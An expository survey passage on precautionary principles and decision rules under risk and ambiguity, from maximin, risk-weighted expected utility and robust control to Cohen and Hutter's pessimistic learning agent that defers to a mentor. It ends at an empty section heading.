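*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which would use maximin to justify strong measures against possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign. Sunstein mentions pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as candidates. Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, because it means rejecting a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities.

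Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that unknown probabilities exist, because we can treat people as if they assign a number to every event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labrador retrievers, but that wouldn't show the dogs know the odds. He concedes that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually give a range, such as 1% to 5%. If the whole range is very low, the objection about infinite risk aversion applies again.

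Gardiner's conditions are also in tension. Sunstein notes that officials who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability. Maximin therefore fits best where officials know enough to consider a threat realistic but too little to estimate its probability, and where protection requires them to give up little that they value.

### Peterson's impossibility theorem

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing acts. His theorem divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal ones, where "fatal" means only that an outcome is bad enough to call for precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of its most general version:

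- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the safer act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and that the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Archimedes:** if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better nonfatal outcome, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
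- **Dominance:** if an act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** preferences cover every pair of acts, never run in both directions at once, and are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. The conflict is clearest between Precaution and Archimedes. Suppose an act has four equally likely results, worth 10, 5, −5 and −10, and only the −10 is fatal. A second act has the same possible results, but the best and worst each have a 15% chance and the two in between each have a 35% chance. Both acts are worth zero on average, because the second act's lower chance of the best result offsets its lower chance of the worst. Someone who considers that offset exact, as Archimedes allows, is indifferent between the acts. But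 if 15% is sufficiently lower than 25%, Precaution requires them to prefer the second act. Peterson concluded that Precaution must be rejected, since the other conditions seem reasonable.

Boyer-Kassem rejects this conclusion for three reasons. One is that the theorem assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, although precaution may matter most when the list is incomplete. For example, people were surprised to learn that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. This objection limits where the theorem applies, but it doesn't give officials a rule for dangers they haven't thought of.

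He also argues that nobody who accepts precaution should accept Archimedes. Peterson himself describes the intuition behind precaution as the thought that some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits don't justify risking them. Someone who thinks this will deny that a change among nonfatal outcomes can balance a change in fatal risk. The reply is fair, but the position it defends is very strict. A surgeon who held it could not choose an operation with a 3% death rate over a treatment with a 1% death rate, even if only the operation could restore the patient's sight.

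Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of Precaution compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use one of two methods. To add illustrative numbers, suppose that method A kills the team in five scenarios with a probability of about 9% each, while method B kills it in one scenario with a probability of 15%. Under Peterson's condition, method A is preferable because 9% is less than 15%, even though its total risk of death is 45%.

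Adding up the fatal probabilities solves this problem, and Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule covering every fatal outcome would be coherent. But only one result was fatal in the four-result example, so adding up makes no difference there. A precautionary rule can satisfy the Archimedes condition only if it lets some benefits outweigh some increases in fatal risk.

### How much evidence should trigger a precaution?

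Carter and Peterson's puzzle about whose losses should set the standard of evidence applies to rules for action as well as to beliefs. Steglich-Petersen answers that officials already have to decide whose losses count when they weigh costs. The threshold probability, C ÷ L, supports this answer, because once officials have put a value on the loss L, the formula also gives them the standard of evidence.

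Steglich-Petersen also explains why high stakes seem to raise the standard for knowledge but lower the standard for precaution. If those who say an activity is safe bear the burden of proof, both standards rise together, because the worse the possible damage, the more certain they must be that the activity is safe.

The other puzzle concerns risks too small to bother with. Most defenders of precaution accept a *de minimis* rule, under which officials ignore sufficiently improbable harms. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s, because many substances can in principle cause cancer but are very unlikely to in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson cite a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion from certain food additives. But a fixed cut-off is hard to defend for larger losses. If officials ignored every risk below one in a million, they would ignore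 a one-in-two-million chance that ten billion people die, an expected 5,000 deaths, even if preventing it cost almost nothing.

Officials must also decide how sure they need to be that a risk is below the cut-off. As the earlier cancer example showed, multiplying an estimate by the chance that it is right makes doubtful risks look smaller. Carter and Peterson consider using separate cut-offs for the risk and for confidence in the estimate, but point out that tiny differences could then have large effects. Suppose officials ignore risks below one in a million only if they are at least 95% confident in the estimate. They would ignore substance A, with an estimated risk of one in 1.1 million and 95.1% confidence, but take precautions against substance B, with an estimated risk of one in a billion and 94.9% confidence.

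The officials can avoid this by asking what the risk would be if each estimate were wrong. If that risk is one in 10,000 for both, the overall risk is about 5.8 in a million for A and 5.1 in a million for B. B is slightly safer, as it should be, and neither risk is small enough to ignore.

Steglich-Petersen's own solution comes close to pessimistic updating. He wants doubt about an estimate to count against the safety of an activity, and admits that this requires officials' probabilities to be biased towards risk. He thinks the burden of proof justifies this bias. Carter and Peterson reply that the burden of proof determines who must provide information, not how to combine it. They seem right, since regulators can demand proof that something is safe, as they do for genetically modified organisms, without believing it is dangerous.

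They also suggest a better reason for caution about doubtful estimates, which is that most risks that reach public debate are not negligible. If so, a wrong estimate near zero is probably too low, and officials can raise it based on the evidence.

### Precautions with risks of their own

Gardiner's requirement that people care little about what they give up makes maximin easier to accept, but it may also make the principle trivial. As Sunstein says, anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Real precautions usually cost much more, and they can be dangerous. Doing everything possible to cut emissions immediately would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Banning genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap, nutritious food.

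In earlier work, Sunstein argued that strong precautionary principles are paralysing. Officials who must prevent every possible harm can't approve a drug that might have dangerous side effects, but they can't ban it either, because patients might die without it. Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds such a strong principle, since most versions apply only to serious threats. That restriction doesn't help with the drug, because both threats are serious.

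The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with such cases by requiring proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Officials first set a safety target, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. If accepting the mere possibility of harm as sufficient evidence would rule out both approving and banning the drug, they make the standard stricter until it rules out only one.

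This ends the paralysis, but it could give bad advice if applied mechanically. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the drug will kill 1,000 people and a 9% chance that banning it will kill 5,000, and that either result would miss the safety target. A 9.5% standard consistently recommends a ban, although the expected deaths are 100 with the drug and 450 without it. The economist Alan Randall's requirement that a precaution should not increase the overall threat would prevent this mistake, but officials would then have to compare the sizes and probabilities of both harms.

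Steel also argues that regulators have erred far more often through delay than through excessive precaution. He found that many supposed cases of overreaction had led to no regulation, and that others had led to mild measures, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. These findings are a good reason to correct a habit of delay, but they provide little evidence about drastic precautions, which were rare in his cases.

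Sometimes it isn't even clear which option is the precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and officials could add iron acetate to it. The treatment would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. Experts disagree about what will happen:

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
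|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, officials do nothing, because the worst result of treatment, −17, is worse than the worst result of doing nothing. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they choose the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Treatment can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so they treat the lake. Philosophers have defended both rules as precautionary. If officials had probabilities and wanted the highest expected value, they should treat the lake if the chance that only treatment will save it is above 5/12, or about 42%.

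Maximin is also a poor guide to dividing a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. All are expensive to prevent. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

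Sunstein would instead weigh how bad the worst cases are against how much people lose by avoiding them, which officials can often judge roughly without probabilities. For example, if a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, maximin implies a ban, but a country that can easily afford the loss should probably allow it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't involve extreme losses. For possible catastrophes of unknown probability, where waiting to learn more would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable even if some prove unnecessary.

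### Putting extra weight on bad outcomes

A choice rule can be cautious without considering only the worst case. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends risk-weighted expected utility, which considers every outcome but can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

To calculate it, arrange an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The act is certain to be worth at least u₁. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well:

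risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and r is the person's risk function, which describes their attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², good outcomes count for less. If r(p) is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts, as in maximin, an attitude Buchak considers unreasonable.

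In the laboratory example, the staff have a 99.6% credence that the experiment is safe, and a catastrophe has a value of −1,000. Squaring 99.6% gives about 99.2%, so the catastrophe gets a decision weight of about 0.8%. Carrying on is worth −1,000 + 0.992 × 1,000, or about −8, while stopping is worth −5, so the staff stop the experiment, although their credence in danger is still 0.4%. Squaring has the same effect as imagining two independent runs of the experiment and counting only the worse result.

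The 0.8% applies to the worst outcome of a particular act, so it isn't a belief about the experiment. Suppose a safety officer who squares probabilities is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the experiment is dangerous. A colleague who had raised the credence to 0.8% would value the ticket at 0.8 cents. The officer would value it, considered by itself, at far less than 0.4 cents, because danger is the good outcome for someone holding the ticket.

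The extra weight also doesn't compound with new evidence. After an all-clear, the staff's credence in danger falls to 0.1% and the decision weight falls to about 0.2%. Continuing the experiment is then worth about −2, so they resume it.

Buchak applies the theory to a simplified choice about climate policy. Unrestricted emissions have a 5% chance of leading to drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and are otherwise worth 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance to 1% but is otherwise worth 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. If we instead raise the probability of avoiding drastic warming to the power of 2.5, and give the remaining weight to drastic warming, limits have the higher value, at about −248 compared with −764. Large enough benefits from unrestricted emissions could still reverse this result, so the rule avoids the main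 fault of maximin. Buchak adds that her theory satisfies the conditions Peterson thought precaution violated, as long as moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an act better.

### Objections to risk weighting

Defenders of expected utility object that the staff are giving up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 4. Buchak replies that probabilities and utilities don't determine how to weigh a high chance of something fairly good against a low chance of something much better. In her example, law school offers a 99% chance of a career with utility 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of a career with utility 10. Music school has slightly higher expected utility, but someone with only one life may reasonably prefer law school.

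This reply is weaker for repeated choices. Buchak accepts that repetition reduces risk and that we should evaluate a series of choices as a whole. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 independent experiments like the laboratory's, each with a 0.4% chance of a loss of 1,000. About 40 will go wrong, give or take six or so. Squaring the probabilities for the whole series gives a weighted loss of about 4.4 per experiment, so the regulator should let the experiments continue. If the regulator instead squares the probabilities for each experiment separately, the weighted loss is 8 and it would stop them all. The theory's advice depends on which decisions people consider together.

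A cautious choice rule can also lead people to avoid free information. The original test catches 80% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 20% of safe experiments. Before testing, the staff put the danger at 0.1%, and with squaring, carrying on has a weighted loss of about 2.0. They know that they would stop after a warning. Testing and then stopping after any warning has a weighted loss of about 2.2 when evaluated in advance, so they would rather not see the result. If they do test, their average loss on this decision is 1.2, the same as for the staff who overread warnings, because they stop on the same occasions. Unlike those staff, they still have accurate credences to pass on to others.

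Squaring also gives strange results when disaster is nearly certain. If a catastrophe is sure to happen unless a measure creates a 1% chance of escape, the measure is worth 10 under expected utility. Squaring the 1% reduces this to 0.1. People who choose this way would give up a lot to remove small risks but almost nothing for a slim chance of rescue.

Public decisions raise the question of whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She compares this to driving a carpool with broken seatbelts. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off without fixing the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Buchak suggests that the most cautious reasonable person would give the worse half of outcomes about five times the weight of the better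 half, though she calls her figures very speculative.

Future people might also complain about excessive caution if it left them poorer than necessary. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why complaints about risk should count for more, and relies on ordinary moral practice. She also discusses the alternative of assuming an average attitude to risk. That would support weaker precautions, since she thinks most people are much less cautious than her limit.

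The theory also needs probabilities. Buchak leaves open what a group should do when its probabilities are imprecise or its members disagree about them. She points out that if every model gives a disaster at least some minimum probability, precautions may be justified under all of them. Cases are difficult when some models put the risk above the threshold for acting and others put it below.

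## Robust decision-making and worst-case probabilities

When models disagree about how likely a disaster is, officials face ambiguity, meaning they don't know which probabilities are right. They can use robust decision rules to find actions that do tolerably well under every probability they take seriously. Many of these rules calculate a "worst-case" probability as an intermediate step, and this probability can look much like a pessimistic belief.

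### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example of ambiguity. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses a version with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to guess.

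No single probability explains preferring the known urn for bets on both red and black. If you would rather bet on red from the known urn, your credence in red from the unknown urn must be below a half. If you would also rather bet on black from the known urn, your credence in black must be below a half too, but the two credences have to add up to 1. A pessimistic belief doesn't help, because someone who underestimated the number of red balls in the unknown urn would be keen to bet on black from it.

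It may be reasonable to prefer known probabilities to ambiguous ones. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor who thinks each of two patients has a 2/3 chance of having a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, while the evidence about the other is contradictory. Expected utility recommends the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks the doctor may reasonably be more cautious with the second patient. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, advises people facing climate change to stick with expected value and do their best with the probabilities they have. A bettor guessing the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours can even remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose a colour, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. A laboratory can't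 use this method to remove ambiguity about whether its experiment is dangerous.

### Maximizing the lowest expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed replacing the single probability with a set. As Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, sets out their rule, a person calculates an act's expected utility under every probability function in a set C, and values the act at the lowest result:

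value of an act = min over p in C of [sum over states s of p(s) × U(outcome of the act in s)]

The person then picks the act with the highest value. Suppose someone thinks the chance of red from the unknown urn is between 30% and 70%. If utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on red is worth $30 to them, and so is a $100 bet on black. Each is worth less than the same bet on the known urn, which is worth $50. Someone who owned both bets on the unknown urn would be sure of $100, so under the rule the pair is worth $100, not the $60 total of their separate values. Someone who believed that red had exactly a 30% chance would value the bet on black at $70.

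The rule determines what to do when some estimates are above the threshold for acting and others are below it. If the laboratory staff think the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 1%, the lowest expected utility of carrying on is −10, compared with −5 for stopping, so they stop. If the top of the range is 0.45%, they carry on. Plain maximin would stop the experiment in both cases, because it depends only on the worst outcome, the loss of 1,000. The two rules are equivalent when the set contains every possible probability.

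Another rule for sets of probabilities ranks one act above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. This rule is less pessimistic but also less useful here, because with a range of 0.1% to 1% it ranks neither stopping nor carrying on above the other.

The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule counts every probability in the set equally, however few people believe it, a weakness it shares with Elkin's sets of expert opinions. The rule also doesn't specify where the set comes from.

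### Penalizing distance from a reference model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent build the set around one model. In their approach, which comes from engineers' methods for controlling machines, a decision maker has a reference model p but suspects that it is only approximately right. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, imagine a malevolent opponent who replaces p with whatever probabilities q make the decision maker's act look worst. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from p. The original theory runs in continuous time, but for a single decision the value of an act is

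min over q of [sum over s of q(s) × U(s) + θ × R(q)]

Here U(s) is the utility of the act's outcome in state s, and R(q) is the relative entropy of q, the sum over s of q(s) × ln(q(s) ÷ p(s)), which is zero when q equals p and grows as q differs more from p. The number θ represents the decision maker's trust in the reference model. When θ is very large, the penalty for distorting p keeps the opponent's q close to p, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility. When θ is close to zero, the rule approaches maximin.

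Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst-case distribution, the probabilities under which the act does worst once the penalty is included:

q(s) is proportional to p(s) × exp(−U(s) ÷ θ)

Suppose the staff's credence in danger is 0.4% and θ is 500. For carrying on with the experiment, U is −1,000 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. The formula multiplies the weight on danger by exp(2), or about 7.4, and leaves the weight on safety unchanged. The worst-case probability of danger is therefore 0.004 × 7.4 ÷ (0.004 × 7.4 + 0.996), or about 2.9%. For an act that risks only 500, the multiplier is exp(1), or about 2.7, and the worst-case probability is about 1.1%.

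The value of the act, with the penalty included, is −θ × ln(sum over s of p(s) × exp(−U(s) ÷ θ)). For carrying on this is about −12.6, so the staff should pay the 5 to stop. The same formula gives the most they would pay to remove a 0.4% chance of other losses:

| Possible loss | Expected loss at 0.4% | Worst-case probability | Most the staff would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1.1% | 3.4 |
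| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 37% | 232 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 99% | 2,245 |

A value of θ that produces sensible caution about a loss of 1,000 produces something close to Cheney's rule for a loss of 5,000. Hansen and Sargent's other version of the rule avoids this by setting a fixed limit on the relative entropy instead of penalizing the opponent for distorting the model. If the limit lets the staff's 0.4% rise to at most 2.9%, the worst-case probability is 2.9% for every loss in the table, and the staff would pay at most about 144 to remove the risk of losing 5,000. Hansen and colleagues prove that for any limit, some value of θ leads to the same decision in a given problem, but that value must change with the stakes.

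Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, would let the opponent choose only models that are hard to tell from the reference model with the data available. Suppose the laboratory has records of 20 similar experiments, none of which went wrong. The chance of this is about 92% if the danger is 0.4% and 56% if it is 2.9%, so the records can't rule out the higher figure. With 100 experiments and no accidents, the chances are 67% and 5%, and guarding against 2.9% begins to look excessive. The size of the distortion therefore depends partly on evidence, although the staff still have to decide how much doubt to guard against.

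### Is a worst-case probability a belief?

Like pessimistic updating, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of danger by a factor that depends on how bad the danger is. But a staff member using the formula to compare several acts would need a separate credence in the same danger for each act. The worst-case probability is 2.9% for carrying on and 0.4% for stopping. The loss from stopping is 5 whether or not the experiment is dangerous, so the opponent gains nothing by distorting the odds for that act.

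Bratman's side bet leads to the same conclusion. Once the experiment has stopped, a safety officer who uses the robust rule would pay about 0.4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the experiment was dangerous. A colleague with an accurate credence and no interest in robustness would pay the same. While the experiment was running, the officer would have paid nearly 3 cents, because the ticket would then have provided a little insurance against an accident. People with fixed beliefs buy insurance for the same reason.

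The worst-case probability is better understood as a step in evaluating an act, and mistaking it for an estimate can do harm. Suppose the officer reports the probability of danger as 2.9%, and the director, who also wants a robust decision, uses that as the reference model. The formula then turns 2.9% into about 18%. This counts the same severity twice, which the director would have avoided if the officer had reported 0.4% and θ separately.

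### Two readings of one policy

People who see only the final decision may be unable to tell whether it came from a distorted belief. Hansen and colleagues show that the same robust policy can be described in at least three ways: as a game against a malevolent opponent, as accurate beliefs with extra aversion to risk, or as ordinary expected utility with pessimistic beliefs.

Suppose the staff can pay 10x² to remove a share x of the 1,000 loss. With a credence of 0.4% and ordinary expected utility, they minimize 10x² + 4(1 − x) and remove 20% of the loss. If they instead decide robustly with θ = 500, they remove about 52%, and the worst-case probability for that policy is about 1.04%. A pessimist who believed the chance of danger was 1.04% and used ordinary expected utility would minimize 10x² + 10.4(1 − x) and also remove 52%.

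On the other reading, the staff keep their credence at 0.4% but weigh losses differently. Maximizing the robust value is the same as minimizing the average of exp(loss ÷ θ), which grows faster than the loss. On this scale, losing 1,000 counts about 640 times as much as losing 5, rather than 200 times as much. Someone with accurate beliefs and this attitude to risk would also remove 52% of the loss.

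The pessimistic reading holds only if, roughly, it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the opponent moves first. This condition fails if the staff can only stop or carry on. They stop, but the probability that makes stopping look worst is 0.4%, and someone who believed that probability would carry on.

Even when both readings work, the pessimist's credence matches the robust staff's choice in only one problem. If the price of protection halves, the staff remove about 71% of the loss, while the pessimist with a credence of 1.04% removes all of it. To match the staff again, the pessimist would need a credence of about 0.71%, although only the price has changed. The accurate, risk-averse person matches the staff at both prices with the same credence. This seems a good reason to prefer the risk-averse reading when we can observe more than one choice.

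The same problem arises on a larger scale in financial markets. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* explains that a model of risk-averse investors with accurate beliefs can predict the same prices as a model of risk-neutral investors with suitably mistaken beliefs. To tell the two apart, economists need more theory or other evidence, such as surveys of professional forecasters. Using such surveys, Piazzesi and colleagues attributed part of the apparent compensation for risk to distorted beliefs. As with state-dependent utility, asking people about their beliefs can distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well.

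### Updating a set of probabilities

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a single probability distribution, but someone who holds a set of them must also decide whether the evidence should rule some out. Full Bayesian updating keeps them all and applies Bayes' rule to each. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only those that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them.

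Suppose the laboratory staff begin with a range of 0.1% to 1% and run their original test, whose warnings have a likelihood ratio of 4. After a warning, full Bayesian updating gives a range of about 0.4% to 3.9%. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the prior that made the result most likely, which is 1% in this case, and so gives just 3.9%. After an all-clear, it would keep only the most optimistic prior, 0.1%, and put the danger at 0.025%. One weak test result would therefore decide which expert the staff believed, even though the two priors make a warning almost equally likely (20.6% and 20.06%).

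*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) proposes a compromise that drops a prior only if the probability it gave to the evidence is below some fraction of the highest probability any prior gave it. With a fraction of one half, the staff would keep the whole range after either result, but would eventually drop priors that kept predicting badly. Cheng instead moves the whole set part of the way towards the priors that predicted the evidence best. One reason to discard some priors, given in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019), is that people who began in complete ignorance shouldn't have to stay there after learning something. Priors that gave the evidence a very low probability are natural ones to drop.

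These methods can all lead people to make plans they won't carry out. For full Bayesian updating, another of Ellsberg's urns provides an example. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. One ticket pays $100 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and another pays $100 if it is black or yellow. Someone who follows the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule prefers the black-or-yellow ticket, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, since the other might have only a 1/3 chance. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she prefers the red-or-yellow ticket instead, because the chance of red is at least 1/3, while there might be no black balls.

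This can lose her money. Suppose she starts with the red-or-yellow ticket and pays $20 to exchange it. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and she has wasted $20. If it isn't, she pays another $20 to change back and has wasted $40. She could avoid this by predicting her change of mind or committing in advance.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps her consistent in this case, but only through the strange inference that because one ball isn't yellow, the urn contains no yellow balls. She therefore puts the chance of black at 2/3. Partial updating can reverse preferences in other cases. In one of Kovach's examples, the chance of blue is at least 20% and the chance of red at least 10%, so a cautious bettor prefers blue. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow and drops the priors that made that result unlikely, the minimum chances become 25% for blue and 30% for red, so she prefers red.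 Kovach thinks this is a reasonable response. Partial updating can also make the order of evidence matter, because an early observation may remove a prior that later evidence would have supported.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition, called rectangularity, that prevents these reversals. It requires the set to contain every combination of its probabilities for what the person will learn and its probabilities for what follows. For the urn with 30 red balls, this means adding the possibility that there are no yellow balls and also no black ones. The bettor would then prefer the red-or-yellow ticket from the start, so her choices would be consistent. But she knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so this consistency depends on her taking seriously a probability she knows is false.

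A different solution is to distort the belief once and then update it by Bayes' rule. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies investors who don't know a share's average return. Each investor assigns a probability to each possible average and dislikes being unsure which is right. The paper converts this dislike into a prior that gives more weight to poor returns, which the investor then updates using prices. The plan stays consistent because the investor behaves like someone with a single probability function. The distorted prior depends on the investor's goals and dislike of ambiguity, so a colleague with different goals shouldn't use it as a forecast.

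### Wider sets for higher stakes

It is hard to tell whether the set of probabilities in the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule describes what someone believes or how cautious they are. Hill imagines a person who knows nothing about an urn but considers only probabilities of drawing black between 25% and 75%. She may have a reason to rule out the extremes, or she may be willing to risk ignoring them. If an expert reports a set like this to a minister, the minister can't tell how much of it reflects the expert's attitude to uncertainty.

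Hill's solution is to use several nested sets of probabilities. The smallest might contain only a person's best estimate, and each larger set adds probabilities they can exclude with more confidence. Higher-stakes decisions require more confidence in the beliefs they rely on, so they call for a larger set. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient determines which set to use for given stakes. Because the sets describe beliefs and the coefficient describes values, experts can supply the sets and policymakers the coefficient, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the stakes to others.

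Suppose the staff's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 0.4%. They are fairly confident that it is between 0.2% and 0.8%, and very confident that it is between 0.1% and 2%. When an experiment could cause a loss of 100 and stopping it would lose 0.5, they use their best estimate. The expected loss is 0.4, so they carry on. When an experiment could cause a loss of 1,000 and stopping it would lose 5, they use the highest probability in the 0.2% to 0.8% range. The expected loss is then 8, so they stop. Expected utility would treat the two experiments alike, because the threshold probability for stopping is 0.5% in both. However large the possible loss, the staff never use a probability above 2% unless they consider a wider range.

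Climate scientists already report something like nested sets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Hill quotes its findings that this warming is "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, with high confidence, and "very likely" (at least 90%) to be below 5°C, with medium confidence. An official making a minor decision can use both findings and assume at most a 10% chance of more than 5°C. If the decision is important enough to require high confidence, the official can use only the first finding, which allows up to a 34% chance of more than 5°C.

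Critics usually object that if stakes affect betting odds, someone could exploit the bettor with a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill shows that his rule avoids this because it lets people have different buying and selling prices for the same bet. If an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones, a cautious person might pay at most $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and sell the same bet for no less than $800,000. She might pay much more than 10 cents for a bet that wins only $1 on black.

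A more serious problem is deciding what counts as one decision, because Hill's rule becomes more cautious as the total stakes grow. If the director separately reviews ten experiments that each risk 100, the staff carry on with all of them. If the director reviews them as one programme with 1,000 at stake, the same estimates may lead the staff to stop them all. Buchak's rule also depends on grouping, but it becomes less cautious when many independent risks are considered together.

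### Testing plans against scenarios

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making. Analysts there often begin without agreed probabilities. They simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, search the results for the conditions that make it fail, revise it to deal with those conditions, and compare the trade-offs of each version. A city might find that its planned reservoir runs dry only if rainfall drops by more than 10% and demand grows by more than 20%.

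The city can now ask how probable that combination would have to be to justify a larger reservoir. This is the threshold probability again, and people who disagree about the climate may still agree on whether the actual probability is above or below it. The method is only as good as the list of futures, though, and the share of simulations in which a plan fails isn't the probability that it will fail. If a reservoir runs dry in 30% of the simulations, that may only mean that the analysts simulated a lot of droughts.

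### A pessimistic learning agent

A list of scenarios can't include a disaster that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized AI agent to avoid such disasters. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to obtain rewards and learns from the results. In a complicated world, its designers can't define every bad outcome, so they can't forbid them all.

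The agent starts with a prior over many models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it collects the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its credence, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This is a version of the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule in which the evidence determines the set of models. The pessimism affects the agent's choice of policy but not its credences.

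Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to its credences, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the next action if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

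Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event that has never happened before, even if its designers don't know how to describe that event.

The proof relies on a model that matches the real world until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero. While the event hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the gloomy one less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep the gloomy model in the set, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection fails is at most

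(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior credence in the true model and c is the gloomy model's prior credence divided by w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to ignore no more than a ten-millionth of its credence. A long period of instruction by the mentor could reduce this demand by raising the credence in the true model before the agent takes over.

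The guarantees cover only events that the mentor wouldn't cause and that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. They also assume that the agent's prior includes the true models of the world and the mentor, and that real rewards never fall to zero. The general version of the agent needs far too much computation to build, and the performance results establish what happens eventually but not how soon.

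A pessimistic agent can still act differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads always earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer could therefore become almost certain that the mentor wasn't making the choices. If the mentor had made them all, the observer would probably never have become so certain of this.

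### Pessimism in the agent's prior

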